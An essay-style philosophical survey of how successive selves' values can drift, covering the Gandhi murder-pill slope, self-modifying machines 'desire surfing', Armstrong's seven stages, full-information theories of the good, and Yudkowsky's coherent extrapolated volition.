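The model resembles the example of the thousand cups of coffee, but in that example a single drinker's preferences violated transitivity. Here each self can rank every possible successor by how close the successor's number is to its own, and that ranking is complete and transitive, so conflict arises only between different selves.

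Tolerating small changes allows drift but doesn't cause it. If each step were a coin toss between 5 points up and 5 points down, the typical distance from the start after 20 steps would be about 5 × √20, or 22 points. Covering all 100 points in 20 steps requires something that pushes every step in the same direction.

### The pill in small doses

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2012) imagines a Gandhi who would refuse the murder pill even for $1 million. Someone then offers him the same sum for a pill that makes him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. A man with 99 per cent of Gandhi's reluctance is still very unlikely to hurt anyone, and the money could save lives, so he accepts. He then receives the same offer after every pill.

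The original Gandhi might decide on reflection that he can safely take five pills and no more. Unfortunately, he does not decide about the sixth. That decision falls to a Gandhi at 95 per cent, who cares slightly less about pacifism and is comfortable with going down to 90. Alexander supposes that every Gandhi would accept a successor up to five points more murderous than himself, and the series ends with Gandhi killing people in the streets of Delhi. (This assumes that each pill removes one percentage point. If it removed 1 per cent of whatever reluctance was left, Gandhi would still have 37 per cent of it after 100 pills.)

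A fixed tolerance of five points may understate how quickly his values would change, because a man who cares less about pacifism might also worry less about losing more of it. Suppose tolerance grows as reluctance shrinks, so that a Gandhi at 50 accepts a fall of 10 points. If each Gandhi falls as far as he will accept, the series reaches the bottom in 12 rounds instead of 20.

The original Gandhi is right about what each pill does. His mistake is to expect his successor to stop where he would have stopped. Suppose instead that every Gandhi could foresee what all the later ones would do, and took the next pill only if the Gandhi who finally resulted would be within five points of himself. The outcome can be worked out from the bottom of the scale:

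- A Gandhi at 5 or below knows that the pills will take him to 0. That is close enough for him, so he continues.
- A Gandhi at 6 knows that one more pill will lead to 5 and therefore to 0, which is six points away, so he refuses.
- A Gandhi anywhere from 7 to 11 can safely go down to 6, because he knows that the series will stop there.
- A Gandhi at 12 knows that one more pill will take him all the way to 6, so he refuses.

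The stopping points are the multiples of six, and the highest below 100 is 96. The original Gandhi therefore takes four pills, collects $4 million and stops. At 96 he would not object to being at 95, but he refuses a fifth pill because at 95 he would go on to 90.

Foresight thus protects him much as it protects Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent. But the protection is fragile. If the Gandhi at 96 takes one pill by mistake, he ends up losing six points instead of one. If the scale had no bottom, he could not start the calculation. Every Gandhi must also be sure that his successors will reason as carefully as he does. Alexander instead suggests that Gandhi bind himself in advance to stop after five pills.

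Alexander finds the same pattern in someone who plays a computer game in the evening and means to go to bed at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep. The same happens at 12:10, and the player is still up at sunrise. Here the passage of time, rather than a pill, changes what the player prefers, as it did for the person choosing between one apple and two. But the player will probably regret it at work the next day, unlike the murderous Gandhi, who no longer has the values that would make him regret what he did.

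According to Alexander, a real slippery slope resembles the Gandhi story when changing the rules also changes people's opinions about how the rules should change. He suspects the Catholic Church reasons that if it gives up one traditional practice, its members may lose some respect for tradition and want to give up more. Without that loss of respect, giving up one practice would not make them readier to give up the next.

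### Desire surfing

In Suber's version, the machine edits its code to satisfy desire A, without anyone having to pay it, and acquires desire B as a side effect. It then edits its code to satisfy B, and acquires desire C. Suber calls this "desire surfing". He sees no reason why the series should end, or why all of the acquired desires should be harmless and acceptable by the machine's earlier standards.

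Suppose a machine that wants an audience for its music sharpens its hearing to compose better. It now finds conversation grating and wants quiet, so it reduces its interest in company. As a result, it no longer cares whether anyone hears its music. Each edit made sense to the machine at the time, but together they removed its original desire for an audience.

Suber thinks there is little to condemn in such a result if the machine agreed to each step beforehand. If someone else had made the composer indifferent to listeners and content to be so, that would have been, in his words, "a horrible imposition", but the composer did it to itself. Others may still step in if its new desires threaten people who have not consented. If the machine is damaging itself, they face the usual question of when paternalism is justified. But if it has only changed, Suber holds that they should leave it alone,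 just as he would not give a younger self a veto.

The argument depends on what the machine consented to. The composer agreed to sharper hearing, but not to the dislike of conversation that came with it, which it did not foresee. Once it had the dislike, it agreed to act on it. Suber describes the machine as pursuing A until B "seemed better", but B may have seemed better only because of the first edit. In that case, the later consent is evidence of what the edit did to the machine, and does little to justify the edit.

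Suber concedes in a footnote that if a machine feels desire B only because it edited itself clumsily under the influence of desire A, one could regard its later consent as resting on mistake or coercion. This exception seems to cover most desire surfing, because by his definition each new desire in the series is a side effect of an edit, and the machines he has in mind understand their own code poorly.

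A defender of Suber could reply that people can consent to a risk without knowing how it will turn out. A patient who agrees to an operation after being told of a 2 per cent risk of nerve damage has not been deceived if the damage occurs. Suber's test of competence requires that a person know the relevant facts, appreciate the risks, give them proper weight and have an unclouded mind. A machine that knew its edits often altered its other desires might pass this test even if it could not predict which ones would change.

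That reply is more convincing for one edit than for 50. The patient knows what nerve damage is and roughly how likely it is, while the machine cannot list the desires it might acquire. A small risk per edit also adds up, as the earlier calculation for 50 edits showed. By accepting the first edit, a machine accepts only that edit's risk, unless it knows many more will follow and agrees to the whole series.

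The later selves may also fail the test of an unclouded mind. Someone who accepts ten drinks in an evening agrees to each one, but the tenth agreement counts for less than the first. Suber himself approves of sobering up friends before they marry or join the army. A drunk friend can reconsider in the morning, when sober. The composer has no such neutral state to return to, unless it kept a copy of its earlier self, and that copy would judge by its earlier values.

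Even perfect consent would show only that nobody had wronged the machine, and perhaps that nobody had the right to stop it. It would not show that the machine's new values are good. If a generous man freely becomes a contented miser, one can think that his family had no business interfering and also that the change is a pity. Suber's argument strongly supports the first judgement but gives no reason to drop the second.

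### Whether an approved series leads somewhere better

Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which is difficult if the policy changes those preferences. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, tries to solve this with what he calls an improving sequence. In such a sequence of baskets of goods, a person prefers each basket to the one before, judging by the preferences that the earlier basket produced.

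Suppose a person would refuse to trade basket x directly for basket z, but would trade x for y and, once used to y, would trade y for z. If no such series of trades leads back from z to x, von Weizsäcker suggests that z is in a sense the better basket, although the person who has x disagrees. He also assumes that people would rather start on a series of improving trades than stay where they are, even if they know it will change what they want.

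He gives an example in which this way of ranking baskets breaks down. There are three baskets, and the person's ranking depends on which one they are used to:

| Used to | Ranks first | Ranks second | Ranks third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

Someone used to A trades it for B, and someone used to B trades it for C, which the person used to A ranked last. Someone used to C then trades it for A, so three approved steps lead back to the start. A series of approved changes therefore doesn't always end somewhere better than it began, since that would make A better than itself. Each ranking in the table is consistent, unlike the preferences of the collector in the money pump, who also went in a circle.

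Similarly, a Gandhi at 0 who tolerates changes of five points would accept $1 million to move up to 1, and with enough payments he would return to 100. Because he would approve each step in either direction, his approval doesn't show which end is better.

Von Weizsäcker rules out circles by making further assumptions. The main one is that preferences are adaptive, meaning that people value what they have more highly once they are used to it. If someone living in Berlin would rather live in Paris, they will still prefer Paris once they have moved there. The preferences in the table meet this condition, so it isn't enough alone to rule out circles. He also assumes, among other things, that people always want more of every good, and that a very small change in the goods or in the preferences never reverses a strict preference. He then proves that improving sequences cannot go in a circle. In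 the summary of a later version, *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), he states that all such sequences avoid circles if and only if preferences are adaptive.

A series of changes can end badly even if it never returns to its starting point. In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, the economist Christoph Vanberg agrees that a person might welcome the series of steps by which they learn to enjoy playing the piano. But people also get used to alcohol and tobacco, and prefer each increase when it comes. It is much less plausible that they would choose in advance to become dependent on either.

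Vanberg also points out that an official could use the claim that z is truly better to skip the intermediate steps and force z on someone who still prefers x, as a parent might make a child practise the piano. The official would be using the consent that the person would have given to gradual change to justify a sudden change that the person refuses. Vanberg argues that if we respect preferences because people should be free to choose, nobody needs to establish which option is truly better. Suber's argument fits this second view, since the composer's consent protects the composer from interference but does not license anyone to turn other composers into recluses.

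### Seven Armstrongs

In the most extreme of the three cases, each self is trying to be good. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that anyone should act on what people would want after a process of idealized self-improvement, as Yudkowsky's proposal for a powerful AI requires. He did not trust the process even when applied to himself. Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, described how it might go:

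1. Armstrong 1 is the man himself. He wants to be more altruistic and to value other humans more.
2. Armstrong 2 wants to go further. He makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and increases his concern for animals.
3. Armstrong 3 wonders why he should value humans more than animals. He extends his altruism equally to all sentient creatures.
4. Armstrong 4 worries that sentience is poorly defined and seems an arbitrary criterion. He extends his altruism to all living things.
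5. Armstrong 5 notices that the line between living and non-living things is also unclear, viruses being an example. He decides to value all worthwhile things, including art and beauty.
6. Armstrong 6 asks what makes a thing worthwhile. Since there may be art in everything, he makes himself value everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks. He concludes that the most moral course is to try to destroy all life and then preserve the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

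At first, Armstrong gives more weight to beings he already cares about. From the third stage on, he mostly changes who or what counts. Each time, he reasons that the boundary of his concern is hard to draw, so he moves it outwards. He can repeat this reasoning as long as any boundary remains. Unlike Gandhi, he doesn't need to be paid to keep going in one direction, because his ideal motivates him.

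Armstrong claims only that such a series is possible, and notes that it could end in other ways, such as complete indifference. If his initial values conflict greatly with Armstrong 7's, he wants the initial ones to prevail. He does not think Armstrong 7's values have special authority because they developed from his own. He is fairly sure that torture could make him accept any values, and nobody would give those values special authority.

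He imagines someone objecting that torture is quite different, because Armstrong 1 himself would wish to follow the path that leads to Armstrong 7. He answers that, now he knows where the path leads, he must change which path he wishes to follow. Perhaps he should be less keen on altruism, leave his motives alone or even avoid learning more. He would otherwise have welcomed altruism, changes to his motives and further learning, but he would rather give one of them up than become Armstrong 7. This position is coherent, because someone who is sure that a conclusion is false can reject the plausible premises that together lead to it before knowing which one is wrong. But it depends on his being entitled to be sure that the conclusion is false.

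In the discussion below the post, Armstrong suggests a test for whether a process is responding to a person's values or replacing them. If ten trillion sets of starting values all led to one of a thousand endings, the process would be determining the result more than the starting values did, and he would consider it flawed. Gandhi's pills are a clear case, since they take every short-sighted Gandhi to 0 wherever he starts. One commenter objects that many good methods turn a vast number of starting points into a few answers. For example, people who begin with different guesses about a sum should finish with the same total. A small number of endings is therefore suspicious only if there is no independent reason to think they are correct.

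### Errors that a wiser self would catch

Many of the commenters on Armstrong's post deny that the series could happen as he describes it. One, moridinamael, expects each self to be more intelligent than the last and so better at noticing mistakes. In this commenter's view, Armstrong 5's decision to "value all worthwhile things" is circular, because it amounts to valuing everything valuable. If Armstrong 1 would not make this mistake, a wiser successor certainly should not. Another commenter, bartimaeus, argues that even if sentience has no sharp boundary, it does not follow that a mosquito is as sentient as a human being. Armstrong 4 could have tried to work out how much each creature should count.

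A third, leplen, argues that value is a matter of comparison, so a man who valued everything equally would in effect value nothing. People value rocks, animals and humans to different degrees, and this distresses them no more than choosing between two brands of cereal distresses shoppers.

Armstrong replies that the example is only illustrative, and invites anyone who finds a step unconvincing to substitute another. He adds that the last Armstrong still has preferences, because he values objects and dislikes their destruction. The invitation is reasonable up to a point, since some of the errors are easy to repair. Armstrong 5 could decide to value works of art and beautiful landscapes for their own sake, which is not circular. Even the last step is consistent, given some strange premises. If every object counts for 1, and a fox eats 1,000 voles in its life, then killing the fox destroys one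 object and saves 1,000.

These repairs show that better logic would not be enough to stop the series. An agent can value a vole as much as a fox, or a rock as much as either, without contradicting itself, however intelligent it becomes. But the commenters' objection still has some force. Armstrong asks readers to doubt that self-improvement leads anywhere good, but the selves in his example become more altruistic without visibly becoming wiser. To justify as much doubt as he wants, he would need an example in which each self knows and understands more than the last and makes no identifiable mistake, yet the result is still appalling.

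### The right to judge before hearing the arguments

Lukas Gloor makes a different objection in the same discussion. He imagines a white man in the eighteenth century who rejects rights for black people because the same reasons would next lead to rights for women. The man is right that the reasons lead there but wrong to treat this as an objection, and he might see why if he worked through the arguments. Gloor concludes that Armstrong 1's opinion of the final result should not count until he has worked through the arguments himself. Armstrong 1's own values may already imply things that he would find even stranger.

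In some parts of ethics, a strange conclusion is also weak evidence of an error. Another commenter cites proofs that every theory of how to value populations of different sizes must violate at least one principle that most people find compelling. Rejecting every theory with a repugnant implication would therefore leave none. Gloor agrees that Armstrong's series has gone wrong, but his reason is the bad reasoning at each stage, not the way the series ends.

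It is unclear what it would mean for Armstrong 1 to hear the arguments. If he works through them in order and each one changes his values, he will be Armstrong 7 by the time he finishes, and his approval will be worth no more than that of a Gandhi at 0. If he listens without changing, he may never see the point of the later arguments. Carinthium, a commenter, proposes simulating a debate between the first self and the last, and accepting the last self's values only if the first is convinced. Viliam_Bur asks how anyone would distinguish this from hypnosis or manipulation. The last self might consider hypnosis an ethical way to communicate with a slower mind.

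Carinthium then proposes forbidding any method that the other party would consider unfair if it had all the facts. Another commenter, khafra, replies that this must mean all the morally relevant facts, and that working out which facts those are is a large part of the original problem. The debate would still be more informative than step-by-step approval, because the judge still has the original values and hears about the end result before taking the first step. But the debate requires a standard of fair persuasion that neither self can be trusted to supply alone.

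### Children and racists

If a first self may reject a last self because their values differ, children may reject their adult selves for the same reason. Vratko_Polak imagines children who discover that they will grow up to care more about work and less about play. They dislike this, call it the problem of growing up, and look for a safe way to prevent it, but most adults would be glad that they failed.

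Armstrong replies that he and his colleagues have considered whether it would be right, or even required, to allow beings with the intelligence of adults and the preferences of children, if that were possible. Another commenter, CAE_Jones, suggests that the children misunderstand what will happen, since adults mostly worry about bills and employment because they have to if they want to keep the kind of life they enjoyed when they were young. On this account, much of growing up is a change in how people pursue the aims they had as children. But some of those aims do disappear. A child who loves a particular game may be right that the adult will find it dull.

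The racist is a harder case for Armstrong, because hardly anyone thinks a racist's initial values should prevail. The commenter nigerweiss considers a rule that an AI may change its model of someone's values only if that person, as they are now, would accept everything the change leads to. This rule would block the path to Armstrong 7, but it would also prevent a committed racist from ever arriving at values without racism, however much he learned. A machine built with the moral values of 1800 would be limited in the same way.

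One way to separate these cases is to ask what produced the change. DanielLC writes that if a better version of himself disagreed with him about animal rights, he would suspect that it knew something he did not, such as what sentience is. If the disagreement came from chaotic drift, he would conclude that someone had worked out the better version incorrectly. Racists commonly believe false things about the people they despise, so new facts can undermine their views. In Armstrong's series, the later selves notice that some categories have vague edges, but Armstrong 1 already knew that, so no new fact explains the change.

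This helps with a racist whose hatred depends on false beliefs, but not with one who would still hate after learning all the facts. Carinthium is willing to accept that such a person's values might never lead them away from racism. Anyone who finds that unacceptable is judging the racist by a moral standard independent of what the racist would approve of at any stage. They could judge Armstrong 7 by the same standard, without needing to give Armstrong 1 a veto.

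### The first forbidden step

Yudkowsky answered Armstrong with an imagined scene in which he shows a young AI the seven stages as an example of what not to do. The AI records the example, then asks him which transition is the first forbidden one and what general rule prohibits it. In a continuation by a commenter called cousin_it, the human admits that he is not clever enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI agrees at once and asks for the general rule that determines which upgrades are safe.

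The joke illustrates a serious problem. Someone who cannot tell which changes to a mind are safe might want a better mind to work it out, but getting a better mind is itself a change whose safety they cannot judge.

Commenters who tried to name the forbidden step did not agree. Their objections to Armstrong's series fall on five of its six transitions:

| Commenter | Step rejected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
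| Manfred | From 1 to 2 | "More altruism" is too vague an aim to preserve anyone's values |
| leplen | From 3 to 4 | Equal altruism towards all sentient creatures is impossible |
| bartimaeus | From 4 to 5 | An unclear boundary does not make all living things count equally |
| moridinamael | From 5 to 6 | "Valuing all worthwhile things" is circular |
| lukstafi | From 6 to 7 | The earlier steps have reasons behind them, but this one is simply wrong |

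Manfred's answer is the most interesting because it questions the first step, which looks the most harmless. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if someone who did not know what they were doing got the first few steps right. Asking for more altruism through a specific and well-understood mechanism might at least reveal the flaws. Viliam_Bur's general rule is not to extend an idea automatically just because it wins applause. This is good advice, but an AI could apply it only if it already knew which extensions were justified.

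The disagreement may not be the commenters' fault. In the numerical model, every step is 5 points long, so a rule that compares each self only with its successor, by the size of the step, can't allow the step from 100 to 95 and forbid the step from 95 to 90. A rule that also refers to the starting point can. For example, a rule to stay within 5 points of 100 allows the first step and forbids the second. Yudkowsky's AI could use this rule to decide which step to refuse, but the same rule would prevent a racist who began at 100 from improving by more than 5 points.

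## What a person would want if better informed

Many philosophers judge a change of values by asking what the person would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well about them. This better-informed version of the person is called the idealized self, and working out what it would want is called extrapolation. The test is an alternative to relying on the person's objection before the change or approval after it, neither of which reliably separates good changes from bad ones.

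### From desires to informed desires

The simplest view, that something is good for a person if they want it, has an obvious counterexample. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) describes someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. People can also lack a desire for something they would enjoy. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) points out that a person who has never tasted pineapple may not want to eat it, yet love it at the first bite.

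Full-information theories define a person's good by what they would want if they were better informed. Sobel traces the idea to Mill, who thought that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option is better for them.

In 1979 the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a procedure for testing whether a person would keep a desire if better informed. The person pictures the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly, at a suitable moment, without anyone adding value judgements. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, and he called a desire rational if it would survive the process. For example, a man who wants to be a concert pianist might picture the daily practice, the travel and the likely income. If he would still want the career afterwards, his desire is rational by Brandt's definition.

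Brandt counted only facts available to the science of a person's own day. Loeb (1995) found this limit implausible. Hardly any doctor in 1900 suspected that cigarettes cause lung cancer, so a smoker's desire to smoke might have survived Brandt's procedure then. It would fail now, although cigarettes were just as harmful in 1900.

Peter Railton, another American philosopher, dropped the limit. In his version, a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they were "fully and vividly informed" about themselves and their circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016), a blog post, retells his example of Lonnie, a dehydrated tourist who must choose between milk and water. Milk would make him feel worse and water better, whatever he believes or wants. An idealized Lonnie would know this and want the actual Lonnie to want water.

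A claim about what an idealized Lonnie would want can be true even if no such Lonnie exists. According to Metapsychology's review of Railton's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, facts about the actual person's dispositions determine what the idealized one would want. Similarly, a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

The Australian philosopher Michael Smith applied a similar idea to reasons for action in the 1990s. On his account, people have reason to do what they would advise themselves to do if they were fully rational.

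### Following an example or taking advice

A person could treat an idealized self as an example and want whatever it wants for itself, or treat it as an adviser and do what it would want the actual person to do.

In *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, Tubert (2016) explains the difference between copying a fully rational version of oneself and following a rational adviser's advice, using a case that Smith adapted from the philosopher Gary Watson. A squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat and is so angry that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. If the actual player walked over, she would lose control and hit her opponent. A rational adviser who knew about her temper would want her to leave the court and calm down.

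Railton and Smith used the advice version to avoid this kind of mistake, which philosophers call the conditional fallacy. The mistake arises because people have some reasons only while they fall short of the ideal. Suppose a woman has a lump that is cancerous. Her idealized self already knows the diagnosis and doesn't need a biopsy, but would want her to have one so that she can get treatment.

If the lump is harmless, however, an adviser who knows this would tell her to skip the biopsy, even though she has good reason to get one. Full information may therefore show what would turn out best for her without showing what is sensible for her to do on the evidence she has.

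An adviser must also decide which of the actual person's desires to respect. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink from a glass of petrol that he thinks is gin. Tubert proposes that the adviser should hold fixed only the desires that do not depend rationally on other desires. The adviser would then respect the man's desire for a gin and tonic but ignore his desire to drink what is in this glass, which depends on the first desire and a false belief.

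In *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, Johnson (1997) disputes that the advice version is an improvement, arguing that the example version can accommodate Smith's cases. He adds that the advice version loses something, because the original theory was meant to connect a person's reasons with what would motivate that person if they were rational. An adviser's desire for someone else to do something is not obviously a motive of that kind.

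Full information also does not make an adviser kind. Shemmer compares the idealized self with a man who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. The man wants this for his own sake, so his wish does not show what is good for the neighbour. If an idealized self wanted a life of leisure for itself and a life of toil for its actual counterpart, we should conclude that it perversely wanted its counterpart to suffer, not that toil was good for anyone.

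The natural repair, requiring the adviser to be benevolent, is circular, because being benevolent towards someone means trying to promote their good, which the theory is meant to define. Shemmer tries a requirement that does not mention the person's good: the adviser may recommend only what it could justify, at least in principle, to someone the actual person has reason to trust. Suppose the idealized self has undergone a religious conversion that is consistent with the facts but not required by them. It may sincerely want the actual person to convert too, but it would have no justification to offer. Shemmer thinks this reading of Railton is coherent but that its verdicts still conflict with ordinary ideas of well-being. More recently, Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) argues that the analysis either gives people no reason to care about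 its verdicts or is circular.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) extended the idea from one person to everybody. Under his proposal, known as CEV, a very powerful AI would act on what humanity would want in better conditions.

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. This case is easy because learning the diamond's location would barely change him. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is how to program a safe AI. He would need years of education to answer it, and might not recognize the person he would become.

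Yudkowsky asks what people would wish under four conditions:

- If they knew more. Fred would ask for box B.
- If they thought faster, which he also takes to include thinking better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week of thought, see a simpler way and prefer it.
- If they were more the people they wished they were. Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of his volition.
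- If they had grown up farther together. People change one another, so a prediction of how someone would develop alone in a padded cell would leave out much of what makes people kinder.

He adds that people should have a say in the extrapolation itself. Before extrapolating Fred's volition, the AI would ask which of his desires Fred wants it to include.

Three terms describe what can go wrong. Spread means the result is unpredictable, as when the best available prediction is a 30 per cent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle means a person's wishes conflict, as when they would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they had none. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree after an explanation. At a medium distance, they would first need long education and argument. At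 a long distance, they would find the result incomprehensible.

The AI would act only where the results converge for each person and cohere between people. Coherence depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but if we rated strength from 0 to 1 and multiplied it by the share of people, the majority might count for 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and the minority for 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

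Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the predictions became too chaotic, the AI would leave the matter open and call a programmer, or shut down.

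He would give humans much less freedom than such an AI to act on these predictions, because people are bad at extrapolation and too fond of running other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer.

### Predicting a successor without creating one

Extrapolating Fred's values describes who he might become without changing him, so he still hates Steve. In this respect, extrapolation is safer than self-modification. If Gandhi had been shown an accurate prediction of his values after 100 pills, he could have rejected them before anyone died in Delhi. Yudkowsky suggests that if people routinely edited themselves, they would see Fred's regret at having wanted to kill Steve as much like his regret at opening the wrong box, because both regrets would be ordinary, predictable consequences of something he could easily do.

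The difference between prediction and self-modification disappears if Fred gives himself the values that the prediction describes. Any error in the prediction then becomes an error in his values, and he may no longer want to correct it. The difference can also disappear gradually. If a powerful AI arranged schools, laws and entertainment to suit humanity's extrapolated values, children who grew up in that world might well acquire those values without anyone editing their minds. Finally, if the only accurate way to predict Fred's values were to simulate him in full detail, the simulation might itself be a person with the new values, so a successor would exist even though Fred himself was unchanged.

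### Whether one mind can know every life

According to Railton, the idealized self knows what each life open to the person would be like. Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that this requirement is unworkable. Suppose the idealized self has to compare life in an isolated village with life as a surgeon in a large city. If some things can only be learned by experience, as Frank Jackson's Mary learned what red looks like, then reports of the two lives would not be enough, and the idealized self would have to live both.

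If she lives as a surgeon first, she will remember operating theatres when she reaches the village, so she cannot learn what the village is like for somebody who has never known anything else. Starting in the village causes the same problem in reverse. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end. But she may have judged the village better while living there and the city better while working as a surgeon, using the values that each life gave her. The adviser would then have to combine the two verdicts, which is the problem Aneri faced in weighing her selves' utilities.

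Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, also doubted that anyone could compare their possible lives from a neutral standpoint. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains why by contrasting the choice of a life with the choice of an ice cream. Eating liquorice ice cream does not change a person's tastes, so she can try peach afterwards and compare. But someone choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of stubborn obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

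Norlin doubts that Rosati's argument proves such an adviser impossible. He thinks it shows only that trying to imagine one raises difficult problems. He also suggests that the theory could require a person to know everything she is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know. This weaker version would avoid many of the difficulties Rosati and Sobel raise, but it would make what is good for someone depend partly on the limits of her mind.

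Another reply is that advisers do not need to rank every pair of lives. A person can know that a life without migraines is better for them than the same life with migraines, without living through both. If every reasonable way of informing the adviser led to the same preference, the theory could adopt that preference. If different ways led to different preferences, the theory could leave the two lives unranked. The resulting ranking would be incomplete, but actual people's preferences are incomplete too.

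Even if a better-informed adviser could exist, she might have no authority over the person she advises. Rosati holds that someone's good must connect with what they care about. In Norlin's summary of her argument, an adviser must be able to empathize with a tactless woman's friends to understand how much the woman hurts them. If the woman lacks empathy, the adviser's wishes may move her no more than the wishes of an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self would move someone who hates chocolate.

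Rosati also objects that full-information theories identify people with their present motives and so neglect the question of what kind of person to be. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals can be part of her motives. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, the empathetic adviser speaks for something she already cares about, but the reply fails if she has no such wish.

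Loeb thinks full-information theories survive their counterexamples because they appeal to two strong intuitions. Roughly, these are that what is good for me should be able to motivate me, and that I am a better judge of it when I know more. He argues that no single theory can do justice to both. More knowledge may make a person's better-informed self a better judge, but it may also make her less like the person she is advising.

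### The order in which facts are learned

If the idealized self learns everything, the order in which it learns should not matter. For beliefs, it often doesn't. Suppose Fred gives box A even odds of containing the diamond. He finds two independent clues. One is four times as likely if the diamond is in A as if it isn't, and the other is half as likely. The odds in favour of A become 1 × 4 × ½ = 2, or 2 to 1, whichever clue he finds first.

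If learning changes what a person cares about, the same experiences in a different order can leave them with different concerns. Suppose a woman's concern for strangers is 40 on a scale of 0 to 100. A visit to a famine region would raise it by 20 points, and a year among cynical colleagues would halve it. If she makes the visit first, her concern rises to 60 and then falls to 30. If she spends the year with the cynics first, it falls to 20 and then rises to 40.

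Sobel describes how careful ice cream testers handle this problem. They cleanse the palate between flavours and vary the order, so that a lingering taste of toothpaste does not count against whichever flavour comes first. This works because the palate recovers. Someone who has spent a year among cynics may have no similar way to remove that year's influence on their later judgments.

An extrapolation could average over all orders to avoid privileging one, but ten experiences can occur in 3,628,800 orders, and some would leave the person unable to learn from the next experience. Excluding the damaging orders requires deciding what counts as damage. Yudkowsky's notion of spread suggests a more modest response. If different orders lead to different values, the extrapolation has no determinate answer on that point, and an AI should give it little weight. In the example above, the woman's concern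 would be between 30 and 40.

How the facts are presented matters as well as their order. Brandt wanted people to confront the facts vividly and often. A man who watches hundreds of hours of slaughterhouse footage may stop wanting to eat meat, perhaps because he now understands what the animals undergo. But a man who watches as much footage of surgery may stop wanting an operation that would save his life. Vivid footage caused disgust in both cases, so the change of desire alone does not show whether either man has learned something that matters.

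### When convergence counts in favour of a result

If a person would reach the same values whatever order they learned the facts in, those values do not depend on which facts they happened to learn first. Agreement between different people is harder to interpret. They may agree because of the process itself, as Armstrong suspected, or because there is a correct answer.

A simple model shows how a process can take over. Suppose that at each round of reflection a person keeps nine-tenths of their previous value and takes one-tenth from a fixed target of 60. The rule is

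new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × 60.

Two people who start at 0 and 100 are 100 points apart. After 50 rounds the gap is 100 × 0.9^50, or about half a point, and both are close to 60. Their starting points had little effect on the result. If the designer had set the target to 20, both would have ended near 20 instead.

This suggests a test that Armstrong's version leaves out, in which the procedure varies as well as the people. If two people agree under one procedure and agree on something quite different under another, the procedure is determining their answer. If they reach the same answer under many procedures that have little in common, their agreement is much better evidence that something other than the procedures' design produced it. The test can still mislead, because all the procedures might share a flaw. For example, their designers might all come from one culture and agree about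 which arguments sound sensible.

Philosophers disagree about how much people's desires would converge if they were better informed. Smith's account of reasons presupposes that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) expects that no one kind of life will suit every individual. He also discusses David Hume's "sensible knave", who knows what justice is and that most people live better by it, but cheats whenever it benefits him. Better information about justice would not reform him, because he is not mistaken about it.

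A participant in *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a forum discussion, denies that reflection would lead all humans to the same values. The knave supports this to some extent, but he is hypothetical, as are the people who would all agree. Nobody has ever fully informed a person, so predictions of agreement and disagreement both go far beyond the evidence. CEV does not need people to agree about everything. It would do less where they disagreed, and almost nothing if they disagreed about everything that matters.

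### The hunter-gatherer and the computer scientist

Alexander Kruel, whose post began the discussion in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, doubts that a person's aims stay the same as they learn more. He compares a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to find out whether a large random pattern could die out completely in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Kruel denies that the hunter-gatherer really wants to solve abstract problems and does not know it yet, because he thinks that people have no set of values that they "really" want and that circumstances largely make them who they are.

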